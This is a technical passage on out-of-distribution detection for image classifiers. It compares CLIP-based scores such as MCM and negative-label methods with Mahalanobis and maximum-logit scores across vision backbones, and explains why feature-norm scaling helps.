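$$\text{MCM}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

A low value suggests an OOD input. If the detector accepts the image, the class with the largest similarity is also the predicted label.

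Here is an example with three ID classes and invented similarities.

| Image | "robin" | "blackbird" | "mallard" | MCM, τ = 1 | MCM, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult robin (ID) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.358 | 1.000 |
| Speckled young robin (ID) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.347 | 0.731 |
| Parakeet (OOD) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.339 | 0.844 |

The largest cosine alone would rank the parakeet as more typical than the young robin, at 0.29 against 0.28. MCM with a temperature of 1 puts the three images in the right order. When $\tau$ is large compared with the differences between cosines,

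$$\text{MCM}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity. The score then measures how far the best match stands above the average one. The parakeet matches all three names about equally well, so it scores low. With a temperature of 0.01, only the closest competitors matter, and the young robin scores lowest because it fits two names.

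Ming and colleagues use a temperature of 1 and found that 10 gave similar results. This follows from the approximation, because raising an already high temperature shrinks the differences between scores without changing their order. With ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset, applying the softmax lowered average FPR95 from 69.1% to 42.7%. Softmax often makes detection worse with ordinary classifiers, as the earlier comparison with the maximum logit showed. Training these classifiers already pushes the correct logit far above the rest, whereas CLIP's similarities stay close together.

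### From CLIP-B to larger models

The 42.7% FPR95 is for CLIP-B/16, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. CLIP-L/14, which has almost three times as many parameters, lowers it to 38.2% and raises AUROC from 90.8% to 91.5%. Most of the improvement is on scene photographs, with FPR95 falling from 37.6% to 29.0% on SUN and from 44.7% to 35.4% on Places, while on Textures it rises slightly, from 57.8% to 59.9%. Averaging the text vectors of five differently worded prompts lowers CLIP-L/14's average FPR95 to 35.2%, a further improvement of about 3 points, compared with about 4.5 points from using the larger model.

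In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) could not reproduce all of Ming and colleagues' results. They measured an FPR95 of 52.2% on iNaturalist with OpenAI's official CLIP-B weights, while Ming and colleagues had reported 30.9%. They attribute the difference to Ming and colleagues having used weights trained on different web data. If they are right, the choice of captioned training images can matter more than moving from CLIP-B to the larger CLIP-L.

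Scale helps more clearly on NINCO. AUROC with MCM was 72.4% for CLIP-B and 78.5% for CLIP-L, both trained on 400 million pairs, and rose to 83.0% for a huge model and 83.4% for a giant one, both trained on LAION-2B. The giant model has almost three times as many parameters as the huge one but gains only 0.4 points, and it still accepts 71% of NINCO images as in-distribution.

### Giving the detector the outliers' names

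A year before MCM, Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the OOD classes as well as the ID classes. They applied a softmax to an image's similarities with all the names and used the total probability of the ID names as the score. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, AUROC rose from 69.5% with the ID names alone to 94.7% with both sets. With house numbers as OOD, adding just the word "number" raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

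Swapping the two CIFAR datasets also gives exactly 94.7%, but the same images and the same 110 names produce the same ranking in reverse, so this result is not independent evidence.

The names of the OOD classes make the task much easier because every OOD image then has a correct label on the list, such as "parakeet" for a photo of a parakeet. CLIP only has to choose between known classes, as it already does in zero-shot classification. The experiment is useful for applications with predictable outliers, but it doesn't show that CLIP can detect inputs from classes nobody thought to name.

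### Thousands of negative labels

NegLabel, the method of Jiang and colleagues, replaces the known outlier names with a large general vocabulary. It takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and measures how close each comes to the ID class names in CLIP's text space. It keeps the 10,000 most distant words as negative labels. If $\tilde{s}_m$ is the image's similarity to negative label $m$, the score is

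$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{s_c/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{\tilde{s}_m/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 0.01$. The numerator adds up all the ID names, so an image that fits two of them is no longer at a disadvantage. Suppose the example above gains one negative label, "parrot", with a similarity of 0.33 to the parakeet and 0.18 to the young robin. The parakeet's score is then 0.02 and the young robin's is above 0.999.

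Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a long list of negative labels helps. If an ID image matches each negative label with probability 1% and an OOD image with probability 2%, independently, then the expected numbers of matches with 100 labels are one and two, and an ID image can easily match more labels than an OOD image by chance. With 10,000 labels, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only about 10 and 14.

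Adding more negative labels helps only up to a point, because real labels overlap in meaning. With CLIP-B, average FPR95 on the four standard sets was 36.1% with 1,000 negative labels, 25.4% with 10,000 and 31.7% with 50,000. The list starts with the words farthest from the ID class names, so a longer list includes more words that also match ID images. Model size mattered less than list length, since CLIP-L reached 24.8% with the same settings.

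On iNaturalist, NegLabel's FPR95 was only 1.9%, probably largely because WordNet contains many plant names. NegLabel did much worse on the near-OOD datasets SSB-hard and NINCO, where its AUROC was 75.2%, about the same as the 76.0% of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k alone and scored by maximum softmax probability.

The 75.2% comes from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose own method, InterNeg, reaches 82.2%. InterNeg also lowers the average FPR95 on the four standard sets to 14.0%. However, besides class names, it uses 16 ID images per class to choose negative labels, and during testing it turns images that look clearly OOD into additional negative text vectors. Better label selection alone lowers FPR95 only from 25.4% to 24.1%, so most of the improvement comes from the test images. *TINS* (2026) also selects negative labels using ID training images.

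### Whose names should the list contain?

NegLabel discards words that are close to the ID names, but near-OOD detection needs those words. If an app classifies 200 kinds of garden bird, NegLabel might well reject "parrot" and keep "carburettor". Asking a language model for likely outliers doesn't automatically solve this. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives a list for ImageNet-1k that is mostly scenery, such as waterfalls, sunsets and glaciers. The paper's method, EOE, also has a prompt for fine-grained outliers.

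*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of choosing the names. Its OOD set contains 655 images from ImageNet-1k's validation set that turned out to belong to none of that dataset's classes. One image, originally labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. More than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or species. The table gives FPR95 in percent for three of the eight image-text models tested and the average of all eight.

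| Negative labels | CLIP-B/16 | CLIP-L/14 | SigLIP2-g | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 87.0 | 84.0 | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| WordNet | 80.2 | 75.3 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| EOE, fine-grained prompt | 79.7 | 74.7 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| Relatives of each ID class | 73.4 | 63.3 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| True names of the OOD classes | 33.6 | 21.5 | 6.0 | 13.8 |

For the fourth row, a language model wrote 20 closely related classes for each ID class, about 19,600 in total. Adding WordNet's words to this list lowered FPR95 slightly further for the three models in the table, but not for the other five. The last row is a larger version of Fort and colleagues' experiment and shows how much detection depends on having the right names. A larger model also benefits more from a better list. CLIP-L beats CLIP-B by 3 points without negative labels, 10 with the related classes and 12 with the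 true names.

The best list depends on the OOD data. On NINCO, the WordNet list alone gave an average FPR95 of 44.9%, the related classes alone gave 50.4%, and the two together gave 40.7%. On iNaturalist, WordNet alone gave 1.2% and the related classes alone gave 40.4%. Combining the two lists is probably best for a developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD inputs to expect.

### Fine-grained classes and missing names

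Fine distinctions are harder for MCM, which uses no negative labels. Its average FPR95 was 83.1% on the closely related images in Fi-ImageNet-1k and 75.6% on the rest. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that captions teach CLIP little fine detail. This fits CLIP-B, which accepts a third of the OOD images even when it has their true names. It fits SigLIP2-g less well, because that model's features evidently contain most of the necessary detail.

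Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that current models' features are good enough and that vocabulary is the limiting factor, but their selection of images favours that conclusion. They excluded 980 of 2,597 candidate images because annotators couldn't settle on a label, so every remaining OOD image has a specific name. An undescribed beetle or an unfamiliar machine part has no such name, and a broader word like "beetle" doesn't help if other beetles are ID.

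Adding labels can also make detection worse when the novel inputs are images of surfaces. On Textures, the eight models had an average FPR95 of 55.3% with MCM. Adding WordNet's labels raised it to 66.4%, and adding the language model's related classes raised it to 72.4%, but adding the correct texture names lowered it to 7.5%. WordNet labels do not always hurt on Textures, since Jiang and colleagues found that they improved detection there with CLIP-B.

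The names of ID classes can also be ambiguous. ImageNet-1k has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and a prompt containing only that word gives both the same vector. MCM then can't exceed 0.5 even on a clear photograph of either. Renaming the classes "crane bird" and "construction crane" would fix this.

Negative labels also cause errors on ID images, as *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) illustrates. A photograph of a daisy had a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" but 0.348 to the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy", so the detector rejected it. A photograph of a beach matched "costa rica" better than "beach", although it was taken elsewhere. NegRefine uses a language model to remove proper nouns and subcategories of ID classes from the list of negative labels.

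### Several objects in one photograph

A photograph of a bee on a flower belongs to the ID class "bee", but the flower may match a negative label. In Ansari and colleagues' example, the two best-matching ID names had similarities to the photograph of 0.302 and 0.291, while the two best-matching negative labels, both flowers, had 0.319 and 0.312. With just these four labels, NegLabel's formula gives the ID names only 14% of the total.

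NegRefine therefore also compares the image with combined captions. The similarity was 0.344 for "bee and tickseed sunflower" and 0.319 for the flower alone, which is evidence that the image contains a bee. With combined captions and the filtered list, NegRefine had an FPR95 of 62.0% on NINCO, compared with 68.7% for NegLabel and 79.3% for MCM, all using CLIP-B.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *GL-MCM* that earlier methods assume one centred object. They add a second score based on the best match in any part of the image, so a small ID object can make the image count as ID even when something else fills most of the frame. Whether it should depends on the application. If a photograph shows a robin and a parakeet at a feeder, the bird app could reasonably name the robin, but a survey of escaped pets would need to flag the photograph.

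Standard benchmarks contain many such images. In a check of 400 images per collection, cited in Ansari et al., 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the Textures images could be assigned to an ImageNet-1k class. The four-set averages above therefore count some correct answers as errors.

### Comparing names with ID images

A fair comparison with image-only distance scores would use the same image encoder and the same clean OOD images, and would state what information about the ID classes each detector is given. Ming and colleagues used CLIP-B as the encoder for both methods and reported an average AUROC of 90.8% for MCM and 73.1% for Mahalanobis distance. But plain Mahalanobis distance is a weak baseline on these features, and Jiang and colleagues report just 61.5% for what appears to be the same method.

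Adaloglou and colleagues tried more scores on their giant CLIP model. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Score | ID information used | ImageNet-1k vs NINCO | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Images | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| MCM | Names | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Energy, labels guessed from names | Images and names | 88.7 | 95.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Labelled images | 81.5 | 73.1 |
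| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Labelled images | 89.3 | 96.3 |
| Energy, true labels | Labelled images | 90.4 | 96.3 |

On NINCO, using only the class names works about as well as using only the unlabelled ID images, and using both is clearly better. For the third row of the table, Adaloglou and colleagues had CLIP label each ID image with the closest class name, then trained a linear layer on those labels. The result was within two points of training on the true labels. The table also shows that how well MCM compares depends on the alternative, because it beats Mahalanobis distance on both tests but loses to relative Mahalanobis distance.

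A detector also needs more than class names, because setting a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs requires a sample of ID images. The bird app's developers would therefore need photographs of the listed species, which they could also use in the score.

Comparisons between the best available image-only and image-text systems give mixed results. On NINCO, the best image-only score with EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 16.9% in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, far below the 40.7% that the eight image-text models averaged with the combined list. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, SigLIP2-g with the related classes did better, with an FPR95 of 51.3% compared with 64.4% for the best of eight image-only models, a 7-billion-parameter DINOv3. The encoders differ, and some settings for both kinds of system were chosen using the test results. The image-text detectors also used a list of related classes from a language model,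 and this extra knowledge explains part of their advantage on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

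## Which backbones favour distance scores and which favour confidence scores?

On most backbones fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, Mahalanobis distance detects OOD images better than maximum logit does. The pretraining objective doesn't reliably predict which backbones are exceptions. Two models with identical pretraining can favour different scores, and published results for CLIP backbones conflict.

### A pool of 296 vision transformers

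For their 2024 study, Müller and Hein combined two public collections of base-size ViTs, which let them compare hundreds of training settings without training any models. The first collection is the pool of 222 models already discussed, from the project behind the AugReg recipe. They cover almost every combination of:

- pretraining on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k
- patches 16 or 32 pixels wide
- seven levels of image augmentation
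- training with or without dropout, which switches off random parts of the network
- a weight decay of 0.03 or 0.1 in pretraining (weight decay steadily shrinks the network's weights)
- a learning rate, or step size, of 0.01 or 0.03 in fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k

The other 74 are CLIP models from *Model soups* (2022), which tested whether averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models improves accuracy. *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU* (2024) describes 72 of them as fine-tunes of a CLIP ViT-B/32 with randomly chosen settings. The remaining two are presumably averaged models, or "soups".

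Each detector was tested on NINCO and on the 17 synthetic-image "unit tests" described earlier. The main comparison used maximum logit, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance.

Mahalanobis distance outperformed maximum logit on NINCO for all 54 ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Its FPR95 ranged from 28.5% to 52.3%, while maximum logit's ranged from 43.3% to 61.7%.

Distance scores no longer had a general lead for models trained on ImageNet-1k alone, although Mahalanobis distance still gave the best results on NINCO, with the relative version slightly ahead of the original. For these models, accuracy was especially closely correlated with detection using maximum logit, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on NINCO. Stronger augmentation improved both accuracy and detection.

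CLIP pretraining reversed the ranking. Distance scores did little better than guessing. Maximum logit was the best score, and energy performed similarly. Using maximum logit, many of the models rejected every synthetic image. Among methods that use features directly, only ReAct worked reasonably well. It caps unusually large feature values and then computes energy from the resulting logits. The soups were among the better detectors with maximum logit but failed completely with nearest-neighbour distance.

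### Good detectors that accept plain noise

Many of the models that did best on NINCO with Mahalanobis distance failed the unit tests, which use synthetic images. A bird app using one of these models might flag a parakeet but accept a black image taken with the lens cap on. Synthetic images often produce short feature vectors, which plain Mahalanobis distance tends to score as typical.

Whether this happened depended mostly on two training settings. The 54 models come from 27 pretrained networks, each fine-tuned once at each of two learning rates. The table shows the average FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the individual results that Müller and Hein report.

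| Weight decay in pretraining | Fine-tuning learning rate | NINCO (%) | Unit tests (%) | Models passing all 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 33 | 0 | 13 of 14 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 36 | 24 | 5 of 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 38 | 52 | 0 of 14 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 38 | 58 | 0 of 13 |

With a learning rate of 0.01, models mostly pass the unit tests, especially after pretraining with the larger weight decay. With 0.03, every model failed at least six tests. The paper's text gives an average FPR95 above 30% for every model at this rate, but its table lists one at 27.5%. The NINCO results differ by only five points across the four groups, so they barely show the problem.

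One pretrained network had an FPR95 of 31.9% on NINCO and 0.0% on the unit tests when fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01. At 0.03, its FPR95 was 34.1% on NINCO and 48.1% on the unit tests, and it failed 14 of the 17 tests. Its ImageNet accuracy was 84.5% at the lower rate and 83.9% at the higher one, so a developer checking only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Another model with 84.5% accuracy failed 13 tests, and one with 79.4% passed them all.

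Maximum logit had no such weakness on these models. With this score, one model failed a single test and the rest passed every test. Maximum logit also did better with the other learning rate on NINCO, averaging 48.6% at 0.03 and 50.2% at 0.01. The best fine-tuning settings therefore depend on which score the detector uses.

Müller and Hein suggest that a larger weight decay gives the features a structure that suits Mahalanobis distance, and that a small learning rate preserves that structure. But in their experiments, all 27 networks failed at least 11 of the unit tests before fine-tuning, so the low learning rate can't simply have preserved an existing ability to reject noise. Fine-tuning must have created that ability, or at least completed it.

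They recommend taking the networks with the highest pretraining accuracy among those pretrained on ImageNet-21k with the larger weight decay, and fine-tuning them gently. Among models with those two settings, higher pretraining accuracy went with lower FPR95 on NINCO (a rank correlation of −0.72). The advice is based on only two values of each setting and one model size. The learning rates also don't carry over to other recipes. *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU*, for example, fine-tuned larger CLIP models at rates between 0.000001 and 0.00003.

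### Twenty-one backbones, score by score

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compares scores on 21 public transformers with more varied pretraining. The table shows the average FPR95 (%) for 15 of them over NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, with ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution dataset. The second column lists the labels each released model was trained on after any label-free or caption-based pretraining. "k-NN" is nearest-neighbour distance.

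| Backbone | Labels used, in order | Max. softmax | Max. logit | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Supervised* | | | | | | |
| AugReg ViT-B | 1k | 56.5 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 44.9 |
| AugReg ViT-B | 21k, 1k | 53.7 | 40.7 | 47.7 | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| AugReg ViT-L | 21k, 1k | 44.8 | 29.8 | 34.3 | 25.3 | 26.9 |
| DeiT3-B | 1k | 55.0 | 59.2 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 40.8 |
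| DeiT3-B | 21k, 1k | 56.7 | 64.3 | 37.0 | 37.6 | 36.6 |
| *Masked modelling* | | | | | | |
| MAE ViT-B | 1k | 54.2 | 55.7 | 44.4 | 43.5 | 41.7 |
| BEiTv2-B | 1k | 52.2 | 50.7 | 42.6 | 40.2 | 39.1 |
| BEiTv2-B | 21k | 38.0 | 25.8 | 35.1 | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| EVA02-B | 1k | 53.2 | 55.3 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 40.3 |
| EVA02-B | 21k | 44.6 | 34.3 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 36.7 |
| EVA02-B | 21k, 1k | 53.0 | 58.9 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
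| *CLIP (LAION-2B)* | | | | | | |
| ViT-B/16 | 1k | 55.2 | 65.3 | 41.1 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 12k, 1k | 49.0 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 33.5 | 32.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 12k, 1k | 45.0 | 43.6 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| *Self-supervised* | | | | | | |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | None | 44.9 | 32.8 | 40.2 | 33.8 | 41.4 |

In this table, whether training ended with fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k predicts the better score more reliably than the pretraining objective does. Every model fine-tuned this way does better with Mahalanobis distance than with maximum logit, whether its pretraining used labels, masks or captions. The three models without this fine-tuning do better with maximum logit, although for DINOv2 the difference is only a point. Of the six backbones not shown, the only exception is a small AugReg ViT, which does better with maximum logit despite being fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

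The better score can change within a single model family, as EVA02-B shows. When the model is trained on ImageNet-21k labels alone, maximum logit beats Mahalanobis distance by 22 points. After further training on ImageNet-1k, Mahalanobis distance wins by 18. Relative Mahalanobis distance lowers the first model's FPR95 from 56.5% to 36.7%, so even there, not all distance scores perform poorly.

The DINOv2 results cast further doubt on Zhao and colleagues' average of 8.9%, which implied an FPR95 of at most 17.8% on NINCO. Janiak and colleagues measured 54.7% with the same kind of score on a base-size DINOv2. Differences in the number of neighbours or in image preparation would have to matter a great deal to explain the gap.

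### Why do the CLIP results disagree?

On the CLIP model fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1k, Mahalanobis distance beats maximum logit by 25 points (40.2% against 65.3%, where lower is better). This contradicts the 2024 study by Müller and Hein, who found that maximum logit worked best on their CLIP models and that distance scores were close to guessing.

The choice of test sets doesn't explain the reversal. On NINCO alone, the set both papers used, Janiak and colleagues report 47.6% with Mahalanobis distance and 79.4% with maximum logit.

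The checkpoints, or released sets of weights, differ in patch size and pretraining data. The soup models are ViT-B/32s fine-tuned from OpenAI's CLIP, although one table in the 2024 paper lists them as B/16. The newer result comes from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B. A B/16 divides the same image into four times as many patches as a B/32, and LAION-2B is about five times as large as OpenAI's dataset. Either difference could change the features. All 72 soup models share one starting point, so they provide many tests of fine-tuning but only one test of CLIP pretraining.

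Fine-tuning recipes also differ, but ordinary variation in them probably doesn't explain everything. The random search that produced the 72 soup models varied the learning rate, weight decay, augmentation, label smoothing and training length (4 to 16 epochs), yet distance scores still did badly on most of the models. A feature of the recipe that all 72 shared could be responsible.

A more troubling explanation is that the two groups' evaluation procedures give different results for the same model. The CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-12k and then ImageNet-1k appears under the same checkpoint name in both the 2025 paper by Müller and Hein and the 2026 paper by Janiak and colleagues. The next table compares the two papers' FPR95 for this model on NINCO, in percent.

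| Score | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 49.7 | 49.2 |
| Maximum logit | 44.0 | 68.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 49.4 | 39.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57.2 | 37.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 49.0 | 37.3 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis distance | 35.8 | 33.6 |

Maximum logit beats plain Mahalanobis distance by 13 points in the earlier paper and loses to it by 31 in the later one. Both papers use the same weights, so neither pretraining nor fine-tuning can explain the reversal.

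The two papers nearly agree on maximum softmax probability and normalised Mahalanobis distance, and disagree most on maximum logit and plain Mahalanobis distance. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits, and normalisation removes the length of the feature vector, while the other two scores keep that information. The two groups' features may therefore point in similar directions but differ in scale, for example because the groups prepared the images differently or read the features from different points in the network. The ten-point gap on nearest-neighbour distance fits this explanation less well, since that score usually uses normalised features too, although a different number of neighbours could account for it.

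The accuracy figures suggest that image preparation differed between the two papers. For all ten checkpoints that clearly match, Janiak and colleagues report ImageNet-1k accuracy 0.8 to 6.5 points lower than in the 2025 paper. For the AugReg ViT-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining, they report 78.5%, compared with 84.5% in the 2025 paper. Using the wrong image size, cropping or colour scaling for a model could lower its accuracy.

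The problem also affects backbones other than CLIP. For the six matching CLIP, EVA02 and DeiT3 checkpoints, FPR95 on NINCO with maximum logit is between 24 and 52 points higher in the later paper. For the four AugReg models, the two papers' results are within eight points. The large table above may therefore make maximum logit look much worse than it is on many of the fine-tuned backbones, and the pattern based on the last stage of training needs to be confirmed by another evaluation.

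The checkpoint or recipe matters even within one group's results. Müller and Hein's FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance was commonly above 90% on the soup models but 57.2% on the CLIP model with the ImageNet-12k stage. To settle the original conflict, someone would need to run a few soup models and the directly fine-tuned ViT-B/16 through both groups' code. Until then, it is unclear whether CLIP backbones favour distance scores, as the 40.2% and 65.3% suggest, or confidence scores, as the 2024 result suggests.

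### Three versions of ResNet-50

For ResNet-50, the training recipe can strongly affect which type of score works better, even when the training images stay the same. Zhang and colleagues benchmarked a ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy that clearly favours confidence scores. Its near-OOD AUROC was 76.5% with maximum logit and 55.4% with Mahalanobis distance.

Müller and Hein tested a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, also on ImageNet-1k alone, that has 80.9% accuracy. The ranking of the scores reverses for this model, with an average FPR95 of 49.5% for Mahalanobis distance and 75.8% for maximum logit. A third version was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images with the same label. Its FPR95 was 95.5% with Mahalanobis distance, no better than guessing, and 48.4% with maximum logit.

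ReAct is just as sensitive. It was one of the best methods on the first ResNet-50, with a far-OOD AUROC of 93.7%, but on the newer one it accepted 99.4% of OOD images. The measures and test sets are not identical, but ReAct's strong performance clearly did not transfer to the newer model.

The best choice of score also depends on architecture. Zhang and colleagues found that relative Mahalanobis distance works much better on transformers than on ResNets, while ReAct loses much of its performance on transformers. *CORE* (2026) reports that feature-based scores differ most between convolutional networks and transformers, and that scores based only on logits are the most consistent. That consistency is useful to a developer who can't test a backbone first, but another score may still outperform maximum logit on a particular model.

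### What the objective can and cannot predict

Müller and Hein's 2025 tests of 44 ImageNet classifiers give the best overall view, because one group evaluated them all. Plain Mahalanobis distance had a lower average FPR95 than maximum logit on 36 of the 44. On NINCO alone, its FPR95 was lower on only 29, so its advantage is less dependable when OOD images resemble ID classes.

Backbones pretrained with masked modelling and then trained on labels favour distance scores most consistently. On the five-set average, Mahalanobis distance beat maximum logit on all ten of the EVA02 and ConvNeXtV2 models. Janiak and colleagues found the same for MAE, BEiTv2 and EVA02 models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, though the reservations about their logit results apply here too. Neither paper compares a masked model trained without labels with enough similar models to isolate the effect of the masked objective.

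Plain Mahalanobis distance can fail on contrastively trained backbones. It failed on the soup models and the contrastive ResNet-50, both of which were trained by comparing the angles between feature vectors. But in the 2025 results it did better than maximum logit on the CLIP variant SigLIP, with an average FPR95 of 28.8% against 41.8%. A developer should therefore test the score on a contrastive backbone before using it, rather than rule it out in advance. Scaling the feature vectors to length one often removes the problem.

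Supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k is even less useful for predicting which type of score will work better. Mahalanobis distance performed best on every ViT-B/16 in the 2024 pool that had this pretraining, but those models all came from one project. On SwinV2-B, which also trained on ImageNet-21k labels, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, far worse than the 38.6% with maximum logit.

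Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can still favour different scores. Two of the public ViT-B/16 models started from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint but used different learning rates and augmentation in fine-tuning. On NINCO, the first did better with Mahalanobis distance (31.3% FPR95) than with maximum logit (45.4%). The second was slightly more accurate on ImageNet-1k, but it did worse on NINCO with both scores and favoured maximum logit (54.6%) over Mahalanobis distance (69.8%).

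## Why does the same distance score succeed on one backbone and fail on another?

Plain Mahalanobis distance often fails on backbones whose feature vectors vary a lot in length. Scaling every vector to length one fixes much of the problem. Large differences between backbones remain, and their explanations are much less certain.

### Two assumptions about the features

Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix.

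Müller and Hein tested both assumptions on SwinV2-B. With Mahalanobis distance, its FPR95 on NINCO is 58.2%, compared with 31.3% for the AugReg ViT-B. This failure is puzzling because both models were trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, and SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%).

Their first test concerns the feature norm, the length of the feature vector. If the features of class $c$ are Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

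$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2,$$

and in high dimensions nearly all lengths fall close to the square root of this value. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has a length of about 32, and 95% of such vectors have lengths between 30.6 and 33.4.

SwinV2-B also has 1,024 feature dimensions, but the lengths of its training features vary far more than a Gaussian model predicts, both within and between classes, and some are extreme. Müller and Hein compared them with artificial features drawn from Gaussians with SwinV2-B's class means and shared covariance, and the lengths of those artificial features varied little. On the AugReg ViT-B, the real lengths were roughly what the Gaussian model predicts.

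The second test compares each class's variance with the shared variance in random directions and averages the squared relative difference. This average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the AugReg ViT-B. Their square roots give the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, about 51% on SwinV2-B and 22% on the ViT.

Unequal feature lengths can cause unequal variances. If one class has the same pattern of features as another but twice the length, its variances are four times as large. A shared covariance is then too wide for the class with short features and too narrow for the class with long ones, so the detector raises too many false alarms on the latter. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the false alarms on SwinV2-B came from only 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If they were spread at random, about 900 classes would have at least one.

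### How a short OOD vector passes as ID

A small example shows the effect of length. Suppose two ID classes have means (10, 0) and (0, 10), both with variance 9 in each direction and no correlation. An OOD image has the feature vector (3, 3), which is short and points midway between the classes. An ID image from the first class has the feature vector (18, 0), which is unusually long but points in exactly the right direction. The OOD image's squared distance to either mean is

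$$\frac{(10-3)^2 + 3^2}{9} = \frac{58}{9} \approx 6.4,$$

and the ID image's distance to its own class mean is $8^2/9 \approx 7.1$. A threshold of 7, which accepts about 97% of ID features, therefore flags the ID image and accepts the OOD one.

Scaling both vectors to length one gives (0.71, 0.71) for the OOD image and (1, 0) for the ID image. The detector must also recompute its statistics from scaled training features, which moves the class means to about (0.95, 0) and (0, 0.95) and reduces the shared variance to about 0.048 in each direction. The OOD image now scores 11.6 and the ID image 0.05, so their order has reversed.

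Relative Mahalanobis distance also gets this example right, without any scaling. It gives 5.6 for the OOD image and 0.8 for the ID one. The ID score is low because the image's feature, (18, 0), is far from the average of all ID features, so a large background term is subtracted. On SwinV2-B the correction is only partial. Relative Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 48.2% on NINCO, which is 10 points lower than plain Mahalanobis distance but 17 points higher than the plain version on scaled features.

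To test the effect of feature length on a real backbone, Müller and Hein multiplied SwinV2-B's features for the OOD images in NINCO by a constant and left the ID features unchanged. The detector rejected every OOD image when they doubled the features and accepted every one when they halved them. It also accepted every one when they multiplied the features by zero, which removes all information about the image.

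The number of dimensions helps explain this strange result. In the two-dimensional example, the zero vector scores 11.1 and the detector flags it. With 1,024 dimensions, Gaussian ID features score about 1,024 on average, and the 95% threshold is about 1,100. The zero vector's score is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, so the detector flags it only if every class mean is more than about 33 standard deviations from the origin.

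Black and single-colour images have short features and often pass for the same reason. The natural OOD images in NINCO, however, had longer features than ID images on average on many of the backbones that Müller and Hein examined. This contradicts earlier work that used a short feature vector as a sign of an OOD input. On SwinV2-B, the score misses many NINCO images because their features are still short enough to pass.

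### What scaling to length one achieves

Müller and Hein call their corrected score Mahalanobis++. It is the normalised Mahalanobis distance of the earlier comparisons, and it divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and covariance:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}.$$

It needs no retraining and no OOD data. The table gives FPR95 in percent for some of the 44 ImageNet classifiers, both averaged over the five OOD sets and on NINCO alone. "Second fine-tune" is another ViT-B fine-tuned from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint as the AugReg ViT-B.

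| Backbone | Five sets, plain | Five sets, normalised | NINCO, plain | NINCO, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 44.5 | 98.3 | 59.6 |
| ViT-B, second fine-tune | 54.2 | 38.2 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B, with ImageNet-12k | 43.2 | 28.1 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| SwinV2-B, with ImageNet-21k | 41.6 | 26.7 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
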